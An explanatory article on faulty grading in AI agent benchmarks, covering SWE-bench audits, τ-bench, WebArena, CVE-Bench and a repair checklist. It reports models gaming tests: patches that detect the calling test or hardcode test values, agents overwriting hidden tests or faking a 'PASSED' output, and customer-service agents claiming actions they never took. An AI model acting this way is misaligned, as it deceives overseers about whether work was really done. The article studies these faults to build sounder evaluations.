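People rarely give complete instructions at work. Someone who asks for a small file manager doesn't usually add that it must not overwrite files in other folders. A competent programmer would know that, and an agent that doesn't is less useful. A benchmark that spells out every such requirement tests how well agents follow directions and may overstate how well they would handle ordinary requests. Brand and Denain similarly criticize SWE-bench Verified because its reviewers removed tasks with unclear instructions, which left a sample that is tidier than most engineers' work.

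Zanoli and colleagues kept the 32 ambiguous columns in their revised benchmark because they think agents should be able to handle unclear requirements. But the football column's description supports either 2009/2010 or 2010/2011, so an agent that chooses one has shown no more skill than an agent that chooses the other. Keeping such a column makes sense only if the agent can find the intended reading somewhere or ask for it.

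One way to judge whether an unstated requirement is fair is to ask whether the agent could have learned it from its environment. If every similar function in a project raises the same type of error, a test can reasonably require a new function to do so too. OpenAI gave its reviewing agents the whole repository so that they could tell which gaps in the instruction the nearby code would fill. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the instruction and the tests, so they may have flagged some details that the code would have settled and missed cases where the existing code made a requirement unreasonable.

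Auditors can disagree about whether a test is fair even when they have the repository. Brand and Denain found a task whose issue reports a bug with negative hours, while its tests also check negative minutes. They were deliberately strict and counted the task as faulty. Under Aggarwal and Hu's rules, the test would be fair, because a reasonable fix would not leave the same bug in closely related inputs. Most maintainers would probably agree with Aggarwal and Hu, since a programmer who fixed only the hours would soon get a second bug report. Brand and Denain say that giving more weight to a project's conventions could lower their estimate of the share of faulty tasks to nearly 5%, the bottom of their range.

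The other way to handle missing requirements is to let the agent ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code samples. It then tested agents with the full issue, the short version, and the short version plus a simulated user whom the agent could question. GPT-4o also played the user. It was given the full issue and the locations of the files to change, and it had to say when that information didn't answer a question.

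When required to ask questions, models solved up to 74% more tasks than when they worked from the short version of the issue alone. Asking brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% of its performance with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B to 54%. Without that requirement, the models almost never asked, and most were poor at recognising when an issue lacked important details. Sonnet 4 was the best at this, telling complete issues from incomplete ones with 89% accuracy. Newer models may ask more readily.

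A simulated user would not make every unfair task fair. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, the user could supply the missing details because they came from the original issue. The person who requested type hints in pylint's diagrams had never heard of `get_annotation`, so a faithful simulation of that person could not supply the name. It could do so only if the builder had given it the tests or the fix, and its answers would then leak part of the solution. An agent can ask questions to find out what the customer wants, but a test that depends on the maintainer's private choices still has to be fixed.

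Newer benchmarks make asking clarifying questions part of the task. *ClarEval* (2026) measures whether coding agents identify missing requirements and penalises redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has agents build new software from clients' incomplete requests, using jobs from the freelance site Upwork.

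## Graders that accept wrong or incomplete work

A test that a maintainer wrote for one fix can also be too weak for another, because it checks the places where the maintainer's own code might have gone wrong, and an agent's patch may go wrong somewhere else. Other kinds of grader have similar gaps. An agent can pass a phrase search by writing down every likely phrase, or a database check by leaving the database unchanged. If the agent can edit the grader, it can pass however thorough the checks are. Zhu and colleagues found that in the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100%.

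False acceptances attract less attention than false rejections, because people investigate failures and seldom reread passes, as in Zanoli and colleagues' audit of ELT-Bench.

### Idle agents, lists of guesses and lenient judges

An idle agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks by leaving the database unchanged. A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that acts can score lower than an idle one because it can make changes it shouldn't.

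The idle agent also looks unusually reliable. τ-bench reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of *k* attempts, and an idle agent gets the same result every time. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 passed 60%, 48% and 40% of single attempts at the airline tasks, but only 44%, 28% and 18% of the tasks in all four attempts. If that version of the benchmark had the same share of refusals, an idle agent would have ranked second by the four-attempt scores.

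In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader also searches the agent's replies for text copied from the database, which can be as short as "4". An agent that prints the whole database and changes nothing passes these tasks and the ones that call for a refusal, which together make up 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks.

WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has the same weakness. Its phrase matching checks only whether the reply contains the expected phrase, so an agent can pass by listing several candidate answers if one of them is correct. It also ignores negation, so a reply that the journey does *not* take 63 minutes would match a key of "63 minutes".

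For some tasks, WebArena instead uses a judging model, which can handle negation but makes other errors. The model accepts an empty reply when the reference answer is "N/A". In one task, a user asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53, and the model marked the answer correct. A search for "63" would have caught the mistake. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults raise scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

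Some state checks look for a side effect of success. In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications with known security flaws. One kind of attack works out what a database contains by sending queries that make it pause whenever a guess is right, then timing the reply. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, but the log records the command even if the database never runs it. An agent could pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5%.

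Other state checks are too narrow. In OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, the grader inspects only the settings and files relevant to the task, so an agent that completes the task but damages something else can still pass.

### Inputs that cannot expose a fault

KernelBench compares a program's output with a reference program's on random inputs, so it catches a faulty program only if the outputs differ on those inputs. One of its tasks is to compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean is always 1/*n*, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/*n* passes. Its answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can write a softmax. Another task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If the random inputs never exceed 2, a program that always returns zero passes.

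The grader also varied only the values of its inputs, not their shape or memory layout. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of programs and write a test for each flaw. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on the full set, which an earlier project had generated. The share of programs judged correct was 31 percentage points lower than with KernelBench's grader.

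Some of those programs may be wrong only for certain users. A program that handles only one shape of input is no use in a general library, but it may be exactly what someone wants if their data always has that shape. Failure on other shapes can count as an error only if the instruction requires the program to handle them.

Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench by correcting the `SLEEP` check and stopping agents from contacting a supposedly banned server directly. These changes lowered success rates by 10%. They describe faults in τ-bench, WebArena and KernelBench but no repairs. Anyone who quotes a score on these benchmarks should give the grader's version, because maintainers can correct a grader without renaming the benchmark.

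### Cases that the tests leave out

Coding benchmarks often accept wrong patches because their tests miss a case. One SWE-bench task asks the agent to make `PolyFit`, a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn, handle missing data. The hidden test blanks out whole rows, so the x and y values are always missing together. IBM's SWE-1.0 agent wrote a patch that removes missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then have different lengths. The patch passes the test but still fails when a row has a y value and no x value.

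*UTBoost* caught this patch with extra tests written by GPT-4o. The researchers ran the new tests on both the human fix and the agents' passing patches. When the results differed, two researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches in Verified (15.7%) and 170 of 599 in Lite (28.4%) were wrong.

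The harness also recorded some test names incorrectly. It reads each name from a log, and when an entry ran over two lines, it sometimes recorded the test's description instead, so one Django task listed a test called "Regression for #9362". Such errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Fixing the log parser exposed 79 wrong passes in Verified and 64 in Lite, some of which the new tests had also caught.

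Together, the two corrections removed 345 passes, 169 from the Verified leaderboard and 176 from the Lite leaderboard. They changed the rank of 11 of the 45 Verified entries (24.4%) and 18 of the 44 Lite entries (40.9%). Some later accounts, including an appendix by Zhu and colleagues, swap these percentages.

The effect on scores was small, with an average Verified entry losing fewer than four passes, or about 0.75 points. But many entries were so close that this reordered them. Amazon's agent had led with 55%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. The true number of wrong passes is probably higher, since GPT-4o's tests will have missed cases too.

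### Rajan's attack on the tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) investigated whether a model could pass while trying not to fix the bug, whereas the agents in *UTBoost* were trying to fix it.

Rajan took 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Astropy and Django projects. The attacking model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the human fix, but was not allowed to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches for each task, and Rajan used the official harness to run the ones the model was fairly confident about.

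A patch that passed at this stage might still be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the human fix, first by text and then by behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short program that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs came from the issue. Rajan called a task "hackable" if any passing patch gave a different result from the human fix on any input.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the issue |
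|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the human fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the patches are blatantly written to pass the tests. One Astropy patch checks which function is calling it and behaves correctly only if the caller is one of two tests. A Django patch should return whatever binary data it receives, but it always returns the word "memoryview", the data used in the test.

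Other patches count as wrong only because they differ from the human fix. Claude 2's repair of the chart library would be an exploit by this definition, because it handles `sharey=2` differently from the human fix, even though the issue never mentions that value. The column for inputs from the issue is closer to what a user would call a failure. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged that the grader had accepted a real hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%).

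Sonnet 4 had passing patches on 14 tasks, which would have made 28.6% of the tasks hackable, but a comparison with the human fix showed that on three of them it had submitted only that fix, exactly or with a trivial change. This was much more common when the attacker had not seen the fix. Of the 91 passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing it, 28 (31%) were the human fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it had been shown the fix and could avoid it. It described one of these patches as a "minimal true fix". Fixing a small bug may be the shortest way to pass its tests, and the model may also have memorized the fix. An audit that counts every passing patch from an attacker as a flaw in the tests will therefore reject some good tests.

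### What an attack rate measures

All three rows of the table used the same tests, so the differences come from the attacker's skill and knowledge. More attempts also raise the rate. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but 35 different tasks, or 71%, over three runs. A rate of 57.8% on these tests therefore applies to one model with a certain amount of information and number of tries. Comparing two benchmarks requires using the same attacker on both.

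The rate also differs from *w*, the share of unsolved tasks that an agent passes in an ordinary evaluation, because an attacker looks for a wrong patch that passes, while most agents try to solve the task. Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks (8.0%), but Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong (0.9%).

That 0.9% is a share of passes, so it must be converted before comparing it with *w*. If an agent scores 70% and 0.9% of its passes are wrong, wrong passes make up 0.63% of all tasks. Assuming no false rejections, about 30.6% of tasks are unsolved, so *w* is about 2% (0.63 / 30.6). Rajan's count is a minimum, because to be counted, a patch had to differ from the reference on a stated requirement and then fail three reviews by models. *TestJack*, another audit, used different models and a different rule and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE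 runs, so the true rate is far from settled.

Rajan also checked whether weak tests raise real scores, using 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. The submissions passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. But an attacker can only hack a task that it can pass in some way, and the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had any passing patch, right or wrong. When Rajan combined the three runs, the submissions still did significantly better on hackable tasks than on other passable ones (p = 0.014). Weak tests therefore probably raise scores, but by much less than 28.6 points.

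### Wrong fixes in training data

Developers also train models on patches that passed the tests, including wrong ones. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 transcripts it had used to train a coding model, each chosen because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the correct fixes, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the correct fix in a case that the issue described.

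Many of those differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 of them wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. Another model agreed about 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only the patches both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person checked the models' judgments. The rate from Opus 5.5's review was 5.4% in a sample from another training set, R2E-Gym, and a stricter review found 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

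One of the wrong patches recognises the random seeds used in the tests and returns answers from a table. Another removes a login service's check for an encrypted connection. Rajan doesn't measure how such examples affect the trained model.

A developer can add a test to block each exploit, but the new test may also be wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the SWE-bench exploits, 65 of the 105 that ran properly (61.9%) failed on the human-written fix. One test expected a Django function to decode special characters, although the function encodes them, so a grader using that test would reject every correct patch.

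Asking a model to judge whether the new tests worked did not solve the problem. In one run, the model rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, they blocked every exploit for only one task. Rajan later kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually found in SWE-smith's data.

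### Holes in recently repaired benchmarks

Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack newer benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose developers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks. The model usually attempted each task twice, once with the information an ordinary agent would get and once with the tests also visible. A passing patch counted as a hack only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed.

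The graders for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 accepted a wrong patch. One task asked for code to rewrite database queries, and the grader accepted a table of the 16 queries in its tests. Another asked for a security option to reject untrusted arguments, and the passing patch rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. The graders for a further 35 tasks accepted patches that Rajan's checks could not classify as right or wrong. The 23% is not comparable with the 57.8% for SWE-bench Verified because the rules for counting a hack were different. Rajan wrote a working test for each of the 23 tasks, which the developers can use to fix the graders.

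Scientific tasks were harder to attack. Sonnet 5.5 found one hack in the 67 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades outputs such as fitted values and reconstructed images. When the model had up to an hour per task to study the problem and try different approaches, it found none in 61 tasks.

Rajan found other weaknesses by corrupting the reference outputs and submitting them to the graders. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted outputs that should have failed. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the lowest value, so it passed a table in which every location was missing. Another accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high. Rajan left that grader unchanged because an expert has to decide how much error the method allows.

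### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A patch can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

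Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR treats that figure as the best achievable result, so a model whose patches are acceptable on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches.

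The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68% is based on only 47 fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the old fixes and treated them more favourably. If so, the adjustment is too small and the real gap is narrower.

The maintainers rejected some patches because the patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests clearly should have failed them. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests barely measure.

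An agent's developer could reply that nobody asked for well-written code. The instruction was a bug report, and the tests measured whether the agent had fixed the bug. If a grader failed patches for breaking a rule the agent had no way of knowing, it would be enforcing an unstated requirement. METR similarly does not conclude from its results that the agents are incapable of producing acceptable patches, because each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after a review, and because METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.

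This is a good defence of the agents when the objection is a matter of taste. It is weaker when the surrounding code makes the convention clear, and it doesn't excuse a patch that leaves the bug in place. It is also little help to a company that wants to know how much of an agent's work it could use without revision.

### Requirements that the agent had been given

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would meet reviewers' requirements if they knew about them. The researchers collected maintainers' requests from real code reviews and built 303 repair tasks around similar requirements in 75 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the extra requirement. In one task, the program has to raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the extra requirement is that the message must name the type. The researchers confirmed that one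 patch could pass the bug tests but fail the requirement tests, and that another could pass both.

Four models received the extra requirement in writing. They produced 644 patches that fixed the bug, and 221 of these (34.3%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5 did best, but 67 of its 227 working patches still broke the requirement.

He and colleagues then repeated the experiment without telling the agents about the requirement. The share of working patches that broke it rose to about 49%. The developer's reply explains some of the violations, but most of them remained even when the agents were told about the requirement.

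All four models also fixed fewer bugs when they had the written requirement. The drop was less than one point for GPT-5.5 but 9.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so part of these differences could be due to chance.

Customer-service agents also receive their rules in advance. In τ-bench, the agent gets the company's policies, but the grader mostly checks the final database. Cao and colleagues use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the right result by improper means. They had GPT-5 read each transcript and check whether the agent had:

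- followed the company's policies and described them accurately;
- reported data correctly and done what it claimed to have done;
- respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

A run had to meet all of these conditions to keep its pass.

| Model | Retail, original score | Retail, after the check | Airline, original score | Airline, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
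| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Mistral had scored higher than Kimi on the retail tasks but fell below it after the check. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds, while GPT-5 sometimes told a customer it would do something and then didn't.

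Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They did not check the runs it had cleared, so it may have missed some violations. The judge, GPT-5, also graded its own runs as well as its competitors', which could have made its results look better.

The instruction contained the policies, so the check doesn't penalize agents for breaking rules they weren't given. But it treats all violations alike, however serious they are. An agent that misstates a rule without affecting the result loses its pass, just like one that makes a forbidden refund. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench. One common violation, which a customer might never notice, was sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same step.

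Audits of individual runs can apply even broader standards. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four of its conditions.

Some of the corrupt successes came from faults in τ-bench itself. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to carry out the action, but the grader still recorded a pass.

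## Checking and repairing tasks before release

A benchmark builder can catch many of these faults before publishing a score. The checks described here start with the quickest. The builder repeats the first two after every repair, because a repair can break something that worked.

This section uses an invented task to show what each check does. When a customer switches plans during a month, a company's billing program charges the full price of both plans. A programmer has already fixed the bug, and a builder turns the fix into a task. The instruction is a customer's complaint: "I switched plans in June and you billed me for both. Please charge me only for the days I had each one." The basic plan costs $30 a month and the premium plan $60, so a customer who switches from basic to premium on 16 June owes $15 for 15 days of basic and $30 for 15 days of premium. The unfixed program charges $90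 instead of $45. The builder uses the programmer's fix as the reference solution and the programmer's tests as the hidden tests.

### Two runs with a known result

The builder first submits the reference solution, which must pass. In the billing task it fails because the hidden test makes an invoice for the current month but checks for $45, which was the right amount in June, when the programmer wrote the test. The builder runs it in July, which has 31 days, so the same switch costs $45.48. The reference solution passes once the builder sets the test's date to June.

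Running a task's reference solution exposes wrong answer keys, missing software and environments that have stopped working. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had problems because packages, online services or web pages had changed since its release. Cheaper models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which ones had this problem. Rerunning the reference solution was more dependable, because every such change broke it. The run also reveals time and memory limits that are too tight. Buchanan and colleagues raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed.

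A pass shows only that one solution works. The programmer wrote the hidden tests for this solution, so it will pass even if the tests reject every other solution.

Bercovich's main advice to authors on this point is to write a reference solution that discovers the answer, since a reviewer can learn more from it. In Terminal-Bench, the reference solution is a script of commands. Bercovich wants the script to examine the system, find the fault and then repair it, as an agent would have to. A script that goes straight to the repair may depend on something only the author knows. For example, an author might plant spelling mistakes in a set of invoices, then write a solution that matches names differing by a few letters. The solution works because the author chose mistakes that suit it, but an agent cannot know which matching method the author had in mind.

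For the billing task, a good script would create an invoice for a customer who switched plans, show the $90 total, trace it to the function that adds up the plans and then change that function. An author could add these steps afterwards for show, so the reviewer has to check whether each step's output would lead someone new to the task to the next step.

The builder then submits no work, which must fail, but in the billing task it passes. The hidden tests import a function named `prorate`, which exists only in the fixed program. On the old code, the import fails before any test runs, and the harness counts zero test failures as a pass. The builder changes the harness so that every named test has to report a pass.

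An idle run would also have exposed the τ-bench tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. These tasks are harder to repair because the correct result is an unchanged database, which an idle agent also leaves. The builder has to grade something else too, such as whether the agent told the customer why the airline does not allow the change.

Both runs test the harness as well as the task. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault that appeared when a new harness used τ-bench's grader. The grader works out the expected result by running the reference solution on the customer database, and it does not restore the database afterwards. This does not affect τ-bench's own harness, because the grader records the agent's result first. Chen's harness graded each conversation again after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result.

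A faulty database check reported success in 94.3% of 4,320 conversations. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the figure was 65.5%. Individual agents' scores fell by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. An agent that did nothing would also have passed the original check. Chen recommends a third run with a known result, in which the grader must accept an alternative wording that the author considers correct.

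### What the agent can read and change

An idle agent does not search for answers, so the builder next lists everything a real agent could read. In the billing task, `git log --all` shows a later commit titled "Charge by the day when customers switch plans", which is reachable from the tag for the next release. The builder deletes the tag and the later commits, keeps the earlier history, and repeats the first two runs.

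The list should also cover what the agent can change. SWE-Lancer's tests were in a password-protected ZIP archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the files in the archive and, without the password, overwrite each test with one that always passes.

A builder can overlook an answer that looks like ordinary project material. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard. One shortcut they looked for was a result already saved in the project's files, which an agent could read instead of running the paper's code. Inspecting files will not, however, show what the model remembers from training.

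### Matching the tests to the instruction

For the fourth check, the builder lists each behaviour the tests grade and looks for the sentence in the instruction that requires it. The customer's request to pay "only for the days I had each one" supports the $45 total. Nothing in the complaint supports testing for a function named `prorate`, so the builder rewrites that test to request an invoice through a function the program already had.

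The builder then works in the other direction, matching each sentence to a test. The customer's request applies to any date, but the tests cover only a mid-month switch, so a patch that charges half the price of each plan would pass. The builder adds a switch on 11 June, for which the customer owes $10 for basic and $40 for premium. The half-price patch fails this test because it charges $45 instead of $50.

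This matching is easier if, as Bercovich advises, tests check the outcome rather than the means. One bad test, for example, checks whether the agent installed a particular data library that the instruction never mentioned. Bercovich also advises keeping instructions short, because each extra detail is another requirement that the tests may miss or contradict.

Task authors are badly placed to check their own tasks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that task authors become fixed on their own solution and take its choices for granted. The researchers used language models to compare each task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction named a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution opened a different file. Another instruction asked for drugs in SMILES, a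 notation for chemical structures, but the grader looked for drug names. The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed.

Tu and colleagues used such a comparison to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models for less than $15. *Anchor* (2026) extends the comparison to the data in business-software tasks, where a solution may rely on records that the environment never loads.

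A person still needs to confirm the models' findings. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a model to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of them, with rates of 14.1% for coding tasks and 41.5% for medical ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model could also read transcripts, it found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. Those 14 made up 58% of its findings on those tasks. Some of its other findings may also have been right, because the maintainers' list was incomplete. The researchers checked 11 findings on other tasks by hand and confirmed about 73% of them. The 25.7% is therefore best read as the share of tasks that a person should inspect.

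### A newcomer and a few agents

A newcomer who has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution now attempts the task from the instruction alone. The newcomer assumes that the customer still had the basic plan on the day of the switch, charges $16 for 16 days of basic and $28 for 14 days of premium, and fails with a total of $44. The builder had checked that the instruction mentioned days, but had not noticed that it didn't say which plan applied on the day of the switch. The builder adds that the new plan applies from that day. Because the first newcomer has learned what the grader accepts and can no longer test the instruction fairly, a second newcomer tries the revised version and passes.

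One newcomer's success is limited evidence that a task's instruction is complete. If half of all competent programmers would guess a missing detail, a single newcomer will overlook the fault half the time, and three working independently will all overlook it one time in eight. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, has two people complete each task independently before several leading agents try it. Newcomers are also poor at detecting instructions that leak the answer, because a leak makes the task easier to pass.

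The last check is a pilot with real agents. The builder gives the billing task to two agents, five times each. The weaker agent passes every time, while the stronger one fails four times. The transcripts show that the stronger agent also corrected a sample invoice in the project's test folder that still showed the old total. The hidden tests make their own changes to that file, and the harness cannot apply them over the agent's changes. The builder therefore has the harness restore the file before grading.

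The details of this example are invented, but a similar fault has occurred in a real benchmark. Dan and colleagues found that the original SWE-Bench Pro harness failed 44 runs by two models because the agents had edited files that the hidden tests also changed.

Bercovich recommends running agents in batches of five and asking what the failures have in common, to find out whether the agents failed because the task is hard or because it is unfair. In one case GPT-5 kept opening the text editor nano and getting stuck in it, which was the agent's own failing. Surprising passes deserve the same attention, especially when agents pass difficult tasks and fail easy ones.

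Pilot runs cannot expose a fault that no current agent reaches. Besides the shortcuts, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in CORE-Bench Hard's tasks. They say most of these errors would have been hard to find earlier because weaker agents did not get far enough to encounter them.

| Check | Faults it exposes | Faults it can miss | Change to the billing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | Wrong keys, broken environments, tight limits | Tests that reject other solutions, leaks | Set the test's date to June |
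| Run an idle agent | Graders that pass no work | Tests that ask for too little | Require every test to report a pass |
| List what the agent can read and change | Leaked answers, exposed tests | Remembered answers | Delete the later tag and commits |
| Match tests and instruction | Unstated, contradictory or untested requirements | Gaps that the reader fills without noticing | Test the invoice total, add a second date |
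| Have a newcomer solve it | Ambiguous or missing information | Weak tests, leaks in the instruction | Say which plan covers the day of the switch |
| Study pilot runs | Rejected methods, unexpected shortcuts | Faults beyond current agents' reach | Restore the sample invoice before grading |

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected checks like these in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 benchmarks used by leading AI companies or honoured at conferences. It has 43 items, according to ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, and three parts:

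- The part on task validity covers tools, environments and the way builders set tasks up. One item requires the harness to clear all old data and state before each task. Another requires it to isolate the agent completely from the correct results. Others call for an automatic reference solver and an inspection of odd results in pilot runs.
- The part on outcome validity has separate items for each kind of grader. A phrase search, for instance, has to cope with "not" and with an agent that lists every possible answer.
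- The part on reporting asks builders to publish their data and code, describe any faults they could not remove and estimate how far those faults move scores.

The third part of the checklist covers reporting, because some faults will remain. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found task validity problems in seven, outcome validity problems in seven and reporting gaps in all ten. In OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which made an agent's score on that section 28 points too low.

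The researchers give a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies, so the total is a poor guide to how inaccurate the benchmark's scores are. A benchmark loses one point whether it fails to describe its data or fails to isolate its tests, though only the second failure lets an agent score 100% without doing any work.

They also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, and report that this cut the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Most of the overestimation came from the check that looked for `SLEEP` in the database log. The other fault surfaced in a pilot, when agents passed the tasks for one kind of attack suspiciously often. The attack has to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server themselves because it was on the same network.

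Several of the checklist's authors had also built CVE-Bench, so they knew where to look for problems, and an outsider using the same checklist might have found fewer.

### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, applied these checks to a large benchmark already in use. Dan and colleagues started with all 731 public tasks. In early rounds they repaired 40 environment images, removed later Git history and had engineers revise 387 tasks that an automated audit had flagged.

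Two further audits then checked for remaining faults. In the first, a model compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. After a person reviewed its findings, 161 tasks remained flagged. In the second, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a judging model decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed. Some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

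Together, the audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers reviewed every flag, each working in a programming language they used professionally. The review took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, not counting the cost of running the agents. The engineers had to cite the file and line that supported each decision.

Dan and colleagues validated repairs by *blind re-implementation*, their version of the newcomer check. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. SWE-Bench Pro Verified relies on trial runs by models to validate repairs.

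A final review of the whole benchmark changed 340 more tasks. In all, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. These 480 tasks made up 66% of the benchmark. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 | The tests need an exact text or function signature that the instruction omits |
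| Instruction contradicts tests | 10 | 5 | The instruction specifies one type of input and the test supplies another |
| Solution in the instruction | 18 | 4 | The text goes through the reference patch file by file |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 | A cache that never stores anything passes |
| Grader or environment fault | 228 | 19 | A program is missing, so a test does not run and counts as failed |
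| Other | 15 | 6 | New wording that corrects no fault |

The 66% overstates how many tasks were unfair. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, and many of these changes only stopped the harness from running unrelated tests. The first four rows, which describe faults in the instructions or tests themselves, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30% for the same benchmark, though the two teams used different categories and may not have chosen the same tasks.

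The new harness also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The old one graded in the environment the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and pass without editing any code.

On all 642 remaining tasks, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. Each task was solved by at least one agent. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, solved all but four (99.4%), so the grader can have wrongly rejected that agent's work on at most four tasks.

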